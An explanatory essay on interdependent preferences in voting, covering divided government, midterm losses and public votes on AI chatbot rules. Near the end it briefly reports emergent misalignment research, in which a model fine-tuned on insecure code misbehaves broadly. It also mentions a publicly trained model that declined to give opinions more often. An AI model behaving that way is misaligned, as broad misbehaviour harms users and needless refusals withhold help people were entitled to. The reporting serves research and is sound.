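When voters fill several offices at once, each office is an issue and each party is a possible answer. In American surveys from 2004 and 2008, between 12 and 19 percent of respondents had interdependent preferences over the presidency and Congress. Most of the rest wanted the same party in both.

Each pair of letters lists the president's party first, so RD means a Republican president with a Democratic Congress. RD and DR are *divided government*, while RR and DD are unified. A voter *splits her ticket* when she votes for different parties for different offices.

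A split ticket does not prove that a voter's preferences are interdependent. A voter with the ranking RD ≻ RR ≻ DD ≻ DR has separable preferences, because she wants a Republican president and a Democratic Congress whichever party wins the other office. She can safely vote for the party she prefers in each race.

### The balancing model

A voter might want divided government because she expects it to produce moderate policies. Morris Fiorina and, in joint work, Alberto Alesina and Howard Rosenthal built models of this idea, known as *policy balancing*. Lacy, Niou and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Preferences for Divided Government*, give the basic version, in which policy is a weighted average:

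$$O = wP_e + (1-w)P_l.$$

Here $P_e$ is the position of the president's party on a left-right scale, $P_l$ is the position of the party that controls Congress, and $w$ is the president's share of influence. If the Democrats are at −1, the Republicans are at 1, and $w = 0.6$, then DD produces a policy of −1, DR −0.2, RD 0.2, and RR 1.

A voter prefers the government whose policy is closer to her own ideal, so her preference between two governments switches at the midpoint between their policies. This gives four cut-points:

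- With a Democratic president, the two possible policies are −1 and −0.2. Voters to the right of −0.6 want a Republican Congress.
- With a Republican president, they are 0.2 and 1. Voters to the left of 0.6 want a Democratic Congress.
- With a Democratic Congress, they are −1 and 0.2. Voters to the right of −0.4 want a Republican president.
- With a Republican Congress, they are −0.2 and 1. Voters to the left of 0.4 want a Democratic president.

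Voters between −0.6 and 0.6 therefore want Congress to go to the party that does not hold the presidency. Only those between −0.4 and 0.4 also want the presidency to go to the party that does not hold Congress. In general, the cut-points are $\pm w$ for Congress and $\pm(1-w)$ for the presidency. As the president's influence grows, more voters have a preference for Congress that depends on who is president, and fewer have a preference for president that depends on which party controls Congress.

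The last column of the table divides 100 imaginary voters among the resulting rankings.

| Voter's ideal policy | Ranking | Interdependent on | Voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −0.6 | DD ≻ DR ≻ RD ≻ RR | Neither office | 40 |
| −0.6 to −0.4 | DR ≻ DD ≻ RD ≻ RR | Congress | 4 |
| −0.4 to 0 | DR ≻ RD ≻ DD ≻ RR | Both | 10 |
| 0 to 0.4 | RD ≻ DR ≻ RR ≻ DD | Both | 8 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | RD ≻ RR ≻ DR ≻ DD | Congress | 4 |
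| Above 0.6 | RR ≻ RD ≻ DR ≻ DD | Neither office | 34 |

For all the interdependent voters, the two offices are substitutes.

If everyone votes sincerely, the Democrats win the presidency with 54 votes and Congress with 52, so the result is DD (the first letter is the president's party, the second is that of Congress). But 60 of the 100 voters prefer DR to DD, and DR also beats RD and RR, so DR loses despite being the Condorcet winner. This happens because the 12 voters whose favourite is RD vote for a Democratic Congress to restrain a Republican president, but the Democrat wins the presidency.

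### Why the president's party might lose midterm elections

The United States elects Congress again two years into each president's term. By then, the 12 voters know that the president is a Democrat, so they switch to the Republicans. The Democratic vote for Congress falls from 52 to 40, and the country gets a Democratic president and a Republican Congress (DR). This can happen without any voter changing her mind about policy or being disappointed in the president.

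Alesina and Rosenthal (1988) modelled this *midterm loss* in *Partisan Cycles in Congressional Elections and the Macroeconomy*. In their version, policy depends on each party's share of the congressional vote, so every vote moves it slightly. With a Democratic president and the numbers above, policy is $-1 + 0.8S$, where $S$ is the Republican share. At the midterm, voters whose ideal policy is to the right of the expected policy vote Republican, and the others vote Democratic. The voter at the cut-point $c$ between these two groups therefore gets exactly the policy she wants.

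If voters' ideals are spread evenly from −2 to 2, the Republican share is $S = (2-c)/4$. Substituting this into $c = -1 + 0.8S$ gives $c = -0.5$ and $S = 0.625$. By symmetry, each party gets half the vote for president, but the winner's party gets only 37.5 percent at the midterm. Real losses are much smaller, partly because few voters are this willing to switch. If the parties move to −1.5 and 1.5 while voters' ideals stay the same, the president's party gets only about 33 percent. Midterm losses should therefore be larger when the parties are more polarised.

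Voters could also anticipate the problem in the presidential year. Fiorina's model assumes that they vote sincerely, while Alesina and Rosenthal (1996), in *A Theory of Divided Government*, let them respond to how others will vote. Since a single vote hardly matters, Alesina and Rosenthal look for results that no group of voters could improve on by changing their votes together. Split tickets, divided government and midterm losses can all still occur in their model. *Moderating Government* adds the pivotal reasoning described earlier, with voters who may decide both elections at once, and also predicts moderate policy.

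### Other reasons to split a ticket, or not to

Voters may want different parties for different jobs. Gary Jacobson suggested that many Americans preferred Republican presidents for foreign policy and Democratic Congresses for domestic policy. Such a voter can split her ticket even though her preferences are separable.

Chari, Jones and Marimon (1997), in *The Economics of Split-Ticket Voting in Representative Democracies*, attribute split tickets to a conflict between local spending and national taxes. Suppose ten districts share all costs equally, and each can have a project that costs $10 million and is worth $6 million to that district. A district gains $5 million from its own project, because it pays only a tenth of the cost. If all ten projects are built, each district pays $10 million and loses $4 million overall. Voters therefore want a representative who wins projects for their district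 and a president who blocks such projects.

This theory also accounts for people who dislike Congress but like their own representative. In the example, as long as the other districts elect big spenders, a voter wants a frugal president whomever her own district elects. She never prefers a frugal representative, so she can vote for each office without guessing who will win the other. Chari and colleagues find that overall spending is too high under a parliamentary system, but under a presidential system only if the president's powers are limited.

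Other voters want one party, even if it isn't their own, to have full control so that it can carry out its programme. A voter with the ranking RR ≻ DD ≻ RD ≻ DR treats the offices as complements, but her sincere ballot is the same straight ticket as a loyal Republican's.

### How many people want divided government

The share of people who say they prefer divided government depends heavily on the survey question. The American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, asks whether it is better for one party to control both the presidency and Congress or for the parties to share control. In five surveys from 1992 to 2012, between 40 and 57 percent preferred divided control. In Gallup (2006), 48 percent did, but in a later Gallup poll only 20 percent did.

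Questions that ask people to choose between divided and unified government don't let partisans say that they want their own party in charge of everything. A Democrat who expects a Republican president may choose divided government as the best she can hope for. In 2004, 65 percent of John Kerry's voters and 52 percent of George W. Bush's preferred divided government. Lacy and colleagues compared this kind of question with conditional questions, which ask which party people want in one branch given who holds the other, in a 2001 survey in Virginia. Strong Democrats favoured divided over unified state government by 44 to 27 percent, but 89 percent of them wanted Democrats in each branch regardless of who held the other.

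Lacy and colleagues therefore recommend asking people to rank all four possible governments, which takes only three clicks when there are two offices and two parties. The table shows their results, with the 24 possible rankings grouped. Half of the 2004 sample answered conditional questions, and the other half ranked the governments.

| Type of preference | 2004, conditional | 2004, ranking | 2008, ranking | 2010, ranking |
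|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separable, same party for both offices | 86.3% | 78.1% | 77.0% | 57.1% |
| Separable, different parties | 1.5% | 7.4% | 4.0% | 6.2% |
| Interdependent on one office | 8.8% | 12.3% | 13.3% | 15.2% |
| Interdependent on both, prefers divided | 1.8% | 1.6% | 4.4% | 16.3% |
| Interdependent on both, prefers unified | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.2% | 5.3% |

The 2010 survey is the outlier, with 37 percent of respondents holding interdependent preferences. That matches the figure from Lacy's earlier survey in Ohio, but the order of the options inflated the 2010 total. When the two divided governments came first on the list, 36 percent of respondents preferred one of them, compared with 26 percent when they came last. The 2004 and 2008 surveys randomised the order.

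The rankings fit the balancing model fairly well. When the president has more influence than Congress, the model allows only four of the 16 interdependent rankings, as in the table of imaginary voters. Among the interdependent respondents who ranked all four governments, 54 percent gave one of those four rankings in 2004 and 66 percent in 2008. If they had answered at random, about a quarter would have done so.

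Mistakes could explain some of this. The most common interdependent rankings, RD ≻ RR ≻ DR ≻ DD and DR ≻ DD ≻ RD ≻ RR, are ordinary partisan rankings with the first two places swapped. In 2008, 9.1 percent of respondents gave one of these, while only 2.7 percent gave the same partisan rankings with the last two places swapped. If mistakes were the whole explanation, and were equally likely at either end of the ranking, the two figures should be similar.

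The model is less accurate in predicting whether voters' preferences are interdependent on both offices or on Congress alone. If moderate voters were spread evenly and the president had 60 percent of the influence, twice as many voters would be interdependent on both offices as on Congress alone. In the surveys, the reverse was true among people whose favourite was a divided government. To match the 2004 and 2008 rankings, the president would need roughly 75 to 85 percent of the influence. Voters may believe the president has that much, or they may simply choose a party for the presidency first and then want Congress to check it.

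### Whether people split tickets on purpose

Burden and Kimball, in *Why Americans Split Their Tickets*, analysed elections from 1952 to 1996 and concluded that Americans produce divided government unintentionally. They argue that voters cross party lines for a familiar incumbent or because the other candidate in their district runs a weak campaign. If this happens in enough districts, the party that lost the presidency wins Congress, even if no voter wanted divided government.

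Asking people about their preferences before the election helps to separate this explanation from balancing. In 2004, only 6 percent of voters who did not want divided government reported splitting their ticket between president and the House of Representatives. Among voters whose first choice was divided government, 27 percent reported doing so in the half of respondents who answered conditional questions, and 53 percent in the half who ranked the possible governments.

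These rates suggest that both explanations are partly right. In the ranking half, 16.7 percent of respondents preferred divided government. If 53 percent of them split their tickets, splitters who wanted divided government made up about 9 percent of all voters, while splitters who did not want it made up about 5 percent. So nearly two-thirds of split tickets came from people who wanted divided government. The same calculation for the other half of the sample gives only one-third. Both estimates include people with separable preferences for different parties, so the share of splitters who were balancing was smaller than either estimate.

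A voter who likes her Democratic representative and the Republican candidate for president might tell an interviewer that she wants a Republican president and a Democratic Congress (RD). Her preference for divided government would then result from her choice of candidates. Lacy and colleagues partly tested for this in 2008 by accounting for whether a voter's representative belonged to the other party. Having such a representative made a split ticket more likely, but the estimated effect was less than half that of preferring divided government. The analysis covered 507 voters and did not measure how much they liked each candidate, so it does not rule out this explanation.

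Voters in the 2010 midterm already knew that the president was a Democrat. Among those whose preferences for both offices were interdependent and who preferred divided government, 46 percent voted Republican for both the House and the Senate, 33 percent split their votes, and 22 percent voted Democratic for both. A voter who only wanted to check the president should have voted Republican for both. But 74 percent of people with interdependent preferences for divided government wanted different parties in the two chambers, which suggests that many disliked concentrated power itself. For them, the House and Senate are two issues rather than one, so a full survey would have to ask about all eight combinations of party control of the presidency, House and Senate.

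### What midterm losses show

Fiorina (1991) reports in *Elections and the Economy in the 1980s* that the president's party had lost House seats in every midterm since the Civil War except 1934. It gained seats again in 1998 and 2002. But these losses have other explanations. A party that has just had an unusually good year is likely to do worse next time, the president's less committed supporters may stay at home, and voters may punish the president for a weak economy.

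The economic explanation and balancing predict different midterm results after a boom. In Alesina and Rosenthal's 1988 model, growth is above average early in a Democratic presidency, yet voters move towards the Republicans at the midterm to moderate policy. If voters only rewarded a good economy, the Democrats should gain. Alesina and Rosenthal reported that their model fitted the postwar elections at least as well as its rivals. Fiorina notes that Jacobson disputed such findings and found economic effects using other statistical models. There were too few midterms to show which explanation was right from American national results alone.

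Germany has more elections to study and allows a sharper test of whether a voter's choice for one office depends on who holds another. State governments send representatives to the Bundesrat, the upper house of the federal parliament, which must approve most major laws. If the federal coalition controls both houses, a moderate voter can restrain it by voting for the opposition in a state election. If the opposition already controls the Bundesrat, she has much less reason to do so.

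In *Electoral balancing, divided government and 'midterm' loss in German elections*, Kern and Hainmueller (2006) studied state elections from 1949 to 2004. They compared each party's vote with its vote in the previous election in the same state, adjusting for lasting differences between state parties and for nationwide changes from year to year. Parties in the federal government lost 4.1 percentage points on average when their coalition controlled both houses, but only 1.3 points when it did not. The smaller loss was no longer statistically significant when they looked only at the two largest parties. The larger loss remained when they left out any one state, added economic data or used shorter periods.

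This is stronger evidence for balancing than midterm losses alone, because a party's ordinary decline after a good year should not depend on who controls the Bundesrat. It is still not decisive, because a government that controls both houses has nobody to share the blame with, so voters who are merely angry might also punish it more.

*Gubernatorial Midterm Slumps* (Folke and Snyder 2012) compares parties that barely won American state governorships with parties that barely lost them. The two groups are about equally popular on average, so later differences between them should come from holding the office. Folke and Snyder found that winning reduced the party's share of seats in the state legislature by about 3.5 percentage points at the next midterm. The design rules out a return to normal after an unusually good year as the explanation. It also rules out *anticipatory balancing*, in which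 voters oppose the expected winner's party in advance, because nobody could have known who would win. Folke and Snyder attributed much of the variation in these losses to balancing and to the state's economy, in about equal parts.

Winning one office can also help a party win another. *Divided Government versus Incumbency Externality Effect* (2011) applied the same method to German towns and found that the mayor's party could receive a bonus of 4 to 6 percentage points. A mayor brings a party publicity and resources, which can outweigh any wish voters have for balance. Parties can also affect results through their choice of candidates. Bos and Judd (2026) point out in *Electoral Competition into Collective Policymaking* that theories of midterm loss largely ignore this.

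### What the decline in split tickets implies

Split tickets have become much rarer. Lacy and colleagues put the share of voters who chose different parties for president and the House at about 17 percent in 2004. After the 2020 election, YouGov put it in the low to middle single digits. Differences between the surveys are unlikely to explain so large a drop.

The 2024 election did little to reverse this trend. Only 16 of the 435 House districts chose different parties for president and the House. Arizona, Michigan, Nevada and Wisconsin all voted for Donald Trump and elected Democratic senators, but close results like these require few split tickets. If a party wins a state's presidential vote by one point and loses its Senate race by one point, one voter in a hundred splitting their ticket can account for the difference.

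The decline in split tickets appears to contradict the balancing model. American parties have moved further apart, which should produce more split tickets if voters stay where they are. With parties at −1.5 and 1.5, for example, voters between −0.9 and 0.9 would want to balance, compared with −0.6 to 0.6 before. On this point the decline favours Burden and Kimball's candidate-based explanation, which predicts fewer split tickets because voters give up more on policy when they choose a likeable candidate from a party whose positions are further from their own.

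The balancing model can explain the decline only if voters have moved apart faster than the parties have. If voters' ideal positions and the parties' positions all moved outward in the same proportion, the share of voters between the cut-points would not change. The explanation does not require everyone to hold extreme views on every issue, because a voter who has come to distrust one party completely will also stop using it as a check on the other.

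A voter can cast a straight ticket and still be balancing the parties. In 2004, a voter who wanted divided government but expected the Republicans to win both branches could sensibly vote Democratic for both, hoping that at least one would change hands. Voters can also balance by voting straight tickets for different parties in different years. The president's party has continued to lose seats at midterms as split tickets have declined. The Republicans lost about 40 House seats in 2018, and the Democrats lost nine in 2022.

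The next midterm is on 3 November 2026. The Republicans have held the presidency and both houses of Congress since January 2025, so the balancing model predicts that they will lose votes. Most competing models predict the same, so researchers could learn little from a Republican loss about why people switched. To find out, they would have to ask people before the election to rank the possible governments, then compare how people with separable preferences and people with interdependent preferences voted in districts with similar candidates.

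## Public votes on how an AI system should behave

Companies that train AI chatbots write rules for how the chatbots should behave, and some have asked the public what those rules should be. Each rule is then an issue, and a complete set of rules is a bundle. None of the main exercises has asked people whether their answer on one rule depends on another, and no published survey seems to have measured how often it does.

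### An invented example with two safeguards

Suppose a developer lets the public decide two settings for a medical chatbot. The first makes it withhold detailed drug doses. The second makes it check who the user is, so that a nurse can get an answer that a child cannot. The users fall into three groups of equal size:

| Group | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 01 | 11 | 00 |
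| B | 01 | 10 | 11 | 00 |
| C | 00 | 10 | 01 | 11 |

Groups A and B each think one safeguard is enough and two would make the chatbot tiresome. Group C wants neither and dislikes identity checks most. If everyone votes sincerely, each safeguard fails by two to one and the chatbot gets neither, the outcome two-thirds of users rank last. Withholding doses alone (10) is the Condorcet winner. The developer would see only that the public had rejected both safeguards by a wide margin.

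### What participants have judged so far

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project on an early exercise of this kind. They used Constitutional AI, a method in which a developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model uses them to judge and revise answers during training. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 American adults helped to write one. On the online platform Polis, participants could agree or disagree with short statements, pass, or add their own. They cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after moderation.

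The researchers sorted participants into two opinion groups by their voting patterns. They scored each statement by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it. A statement with 90 percent support in one group and 80 percent in the other scores 0.72. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.723 to get 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They then merged similar statements by hand and trained a model on the result.

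Participants judged every statement separately, but they could link issues by writing a new statement, such as "The AI should check who the user is before it gives a drug dose." This would only partly help the users in the invented example. Two-thirds of them would agree that the chatbot should have at least one of the two safeguards, but two-thirds would also reject each safeguard, so the majorities would contradict each other, like those in the vote on the old bridge. The scoring rule, which multiplies the two opinion groups' shares of support, would also leave out both safeguards. Only one-third of all users support each safeguard, so the share in at least one group must be one-third or less, and multiplying it by the other group's share cannot raise it.

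The limit of 95 ideas also gives a participant who likes two statements a reason to disagree with the one she likes less, since that could help the other onto the list.

*Apertus* (2025) reports a survey by the developers of a Swiss language model on the eleven principles of a Swiss AI Charter. Respondents said how far chatbots should follow each principle, then ranked the principles by importance. The principle on resolving conflicts between values was among those ranked lower. The ranking shows which principle people would probably give up first, but not whether they want one principle only if another is absent.

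OpenAI, whose public Model Spec describes how its models should behave, asked people about whole answers instead. In its *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each. An answer is a bundle, since it combines a tone, a level of detail and perhaps a warning. Someone who wants either a warning or a refusal, but not both, can express that by ranking the answers. If the four answers to a question about doses matched the four bundles in the invented example, the rankings would show that 10 was the Condorcet winner.

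The next steps can lose this information. OpenAI had a model rank the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. Researchers and a reasoning model then looked for patterns in the disagreements and drafted changes to the Spec, some of which OpenAI adopted after internal review. Nobody asked participants how one change should depend on another. OpenAI acknowledges that participants judged behaviours "in isolation", for example erotica without considering children's safety. A person who would allow erotica only if the chatbot checked users' ages could not express that condition.

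Participants in the same study also rated criteria for each prompt from −10 to 10, and could write and rate criteria of their own. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, turned these ratings into scores for new answers. In the fuller version, each criterion that an answer meets adds its average rating, with more weight for criteria that more people rated. Because these scores are additive, they cannot represent a preference for exactly one of two safeguards. If each safeguard alone scores higher than neither, both have positive ratings, so the two together score highest. A participant could write "use exactly one safeguard" as a criterion, but the researchers did not show written-in criteria to other participants, so only she would rate it.

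When people ranked new answers, they preferred the one with the higher score in a little over 60 percent of comparisons. This is weak evidence about whether preferences are interdependent, because a score based on the average participant will often be wrong about someone with unusual tastes, even if everyone's preferences are additive. The original participants both ranked answers and rated criteria, so a researcher could run a better test by checking whether combinations of criteria help to predict people's rankings after accounting for their ratings of each criterion.

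For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries. Participants compared answers, so the data can show whether a preference about one feature of an answer depends on its other features, but not whether support for one general rule depends on which other rules are adopted.

### Conflicting principles and coupled behaviours

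The users in groups A and B have interdependent preferences, because what they want for one safeguard depends on how the other is set. Two settings can also be linked in ways that don't make anyone's preferences interdependent. The principles behind them may conflict in particular cases, or training a model to do one thing may change how it does another.

Someone may want a chatbot to be honest and kind, whatever else it does, even though some cases may have no answer that is both. In the *CoVal* data, one criterion for an answer about polygyny in rural Senegal was to avoid religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another was to include relevant Islamic context.

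Such conflicts are common in developers' own documents. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) describes a test of twelve leading models on more than 300,000 scenarios, each of which forces a model to put one value before another. The researchers compared the responses and found principles that contradicted each other and passages too vague to settle a case. Where the models disagreed most, they violated their specifications 5 to 13 times as often. *Mind the Gap* (2026) notes that how conflicts between principles are resolved depends largely on the discretion of the people who rate answers and on the training process.

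A developer can settle some conflicts in advance by ranking the principles. *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026) explains that each section of OpenAI's Model Spec has one of five authority levels, and that the section with the higher level prevails in a conflict. Ranking does not settle conflicts between principles at the same level. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes choosing tie-breakers for a constitution as a separate open problem. Approval votes on single principles cannot supply a tie-breaker, because a person who approves of both honesty and kindness has not said which should give way. The organiser also needs to ask voters which principle takes priority, either in general or in a specific kind of case.

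Training can link behaviours that voters regard as unrelated. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts how Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model further trained on code with security flaws also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. When the researchers presented almost the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that this *emergent misalignment* occurs across model families, sizes and training methods, and that its cause is still in dispute. The measured rates depend heavily on who or what judges the answers and where they set the threshold. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the effect also varies between test questions.

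This kind of link restricts the feasible set. The public might vote for a chatbot that writes insecure code on request but otherwise behaves well, and ordinary training might not produce one. As an earlier section showed, issue-by-issue voting can then fail even if everyone's preferences are additive. But the limit depends on the training method. In the experiments on the persona subspace, removing certain patterns from the model's internal activity during training cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero. A combination that is infeasible this year may become feasible later, so the organiser should ask engineers which combinations are currently feasible.

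A milder case arose in the Anthropic exercise. The model trained on the public's constitution reflected Americans' political opinions slightly less well than the comparison model, for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this happened because the model more often declined to give opinions, probably as a result of principles about impartiality. People who voted for impartiality may not have wanted more refusals.

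As with a budget, organisers can tell these links apart by asking people to imagine that every combination is possible. Groups A and B would still want only one safeguard. A voter who opposed insecure code only because it would spoil the chatbot's other behaviour would no longer object.

### The closest evidence on interdependence

*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel et al., 2026) compared two constitutions of ten principles each. When 51 people saw both in full, 41 preferred the same one for their own use. Another 50 people rated principles from the two constitutions one at a time. Their average agreement was 4.4 out of 5 for the popular constitution and 4.6 for the other, and the difference was not significant. Bell and colleagues conclude that approval of a constitution depends partly on how its principles work together.

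That may be true, but voters with separable preferences could produce the same results. People agreed with almost everything, so the ratings had little room to differ. Agreement also does not measure importance. Many participants gave factual accuracy as a reason for their choice between the constitutions, and a voter with additive preferences would favour the one that covered the principle she cared about most. Principles about style might also overlap, which would make them substitutes even for a voter with separable preferences.

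*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a stronger effect in a survey experiment on AI systems that have experiences of their own. The researchers randomly assigned members of the public to two groups of about 250, telling one to assume that safeguards existed and the other to assume that they did not. Opposition was 30 percent with safeguards and 60 percent without. Because assignment was random, the views of at least roughly 30 percent of people must have depended on the safeguards. The question was whether to have such systems at all, so the result does not show how people link settings in an ordinary chatbot.

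In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it put safety first. That figure averages over the other two features, so it does not show whether people's preference on one feature depended on another. The choices were also about regulation rather than how a chatbot should behave.

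### A survey that would measure it

The 95 ideas in the public's constitution form 4,465 pairs, far too many to test. An organiser could start with pairs that people have some reason to link, such as two safeguards against the same danger, or a permission and the protection that might go with it. The test should also include one pair with no plausible link, such as drug doses and emojis, because if many people seem to link those, something is wrong with the questions.

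For the two safeguards, the survey could work like this:

1. Everyone reads sample answers for each setting and learns that the developer can deliver all four combinations. The text says how dangerous the drug is, so that people do not treat an identity check as a hint about the danger.
2. A random half of the respondents say whether the chatbot should withhold detailed doses if it checks who the user is. After some unrelated questions, they say whether it should do so if it does not check.
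3. The other half answer one of these two questions twice, with the same gap in between.
4. The organiser repeats the procedure with new respondents in the other direction, asking about identity checks with and without the limit on doses.
5. At the end, everyone ranks the four combinations.

Suppose 40 percent of the first half change their answer, and 18 percent of the second half do. The correction for inconsistent answers from the earlier section on surveys gives

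$$\frac{0.40 - 0.18}{1 - 2 \times 0.18} \approx 0.34,$$

so about a third of people have interdependent preferences on doses. With 1,000 people in each half, the margin of error is about five percentage points. The final rankings show whether this interdependence would change the result of the vote.

The wording needs a separate check. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that people often endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered. "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" might get different levels of support even though they mean the same thing. The organiser could ask some respondents whether the chatbot should withhold doses and others whether it should provide them, then compare the results.

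### The case for asking about one rule at a time

Broad principles may be much closer to separable than detailed settings. Most people probably want a chatbot to be truthful whatever its other rules say. The Anthropic exercise also had a wide margin for error, because a statement needed the agreement of at least 72 percent of each opinion group to reach a score of 0.723. Even if 20 percent of participants agreed with it only on the assumption that some other principle would also be adopted, a majority would still want it unconditionally. But this margin doesn't help statements that were left out. A safeguard can miss the cut-off because many of its potential supporters hoped for a different safeguard, as in the invented example.

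Agreement on broad principles also leaves many detailed choices open. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed data from 1,396 people who said how much they valued qualities such as safety and factual accuracy, then rated 29,347 chatbot answers. People who gave a quality high priority favoured models that others saw as strong on it, but did not favour answers with more of the measurable features the researchers had chosen to represent it. A developer therefore learns little from a vote for "be safe" about whether to withhold doses, check identities or do both, and preferences about such details are the most likely to be interdependent.

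Developers can also use their own judgment to repair a bad combination. An editor who noticed that the public had rejected both safeguards, but wanted at least one, would probably add one. Huang and colleagues merged statements by hand, OpenAI weighed public preferences against safety policy and practical limits, and Hitzig and colleagues produced a shorter list that kept only compatible criteria. Such editing makes the worst outcomes less likely, but it leaves the final choice to the developer. OpenAI did not ask participants to confirm its proposals. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026 after consulting more than a dozen outside reviewers. One of them, the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, noted that the company does not present it as coming from the governed, according to Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026).

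Frequent revision can repair some mistakes too. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a process for changing individual elements over time. Suppose the medical chatbot has no safeguards, and users, knowing this, vote on whether to make it withhold doses. Groups A and B say yes, since they prefer 10 to 00. Everyone then rejects a proposal to add identity checks. But whoever sets the order of proposals decides which safeguard the users get, because if the identity checks come up first, they pass and the limit on doses fails, even though groups A and C prefer the limit on doses to the identity checks.

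*Living constitutions* (2026) proposes a constitution that the public keeps revising, in which each provision is labelled settled, contested or underdetermined. In simulations, the process worked with up to half of the citizens acting in bad faith, provided that three-quarters of the people in the deliberating body meant well. The researchers have not tested it with real participants. None of the three labels shows that support for one provision depends on another, but a developer could add a label that does.

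Asking people about whole constitutions would account for every link between issues, but it demands much more of them. Lundgren and Tallberg limited their proposals to three features to keep the comparison manageable. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests giving the task to 100 randomly selected citizens. After three months of training, they would choose three complete constitutions from those submitted by AI companies, research organisations and large public petitions, and companies would have to adopt one of the three to win certain federal contracts. The citizens could weigh each constitution as a whole, but at first they could choose only among the submitted combinations.

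A developer could ask far less of participants by using a block ballot for the few settings that a survey shows to be linked. For the medical chatbot, that means one question with four options. Before adopting the result, the developer could show participants the complete set of rules beside one or two close alternatives and ask which they prefer. In the invented example, two-thirds of participants would choose either safeguard over none.
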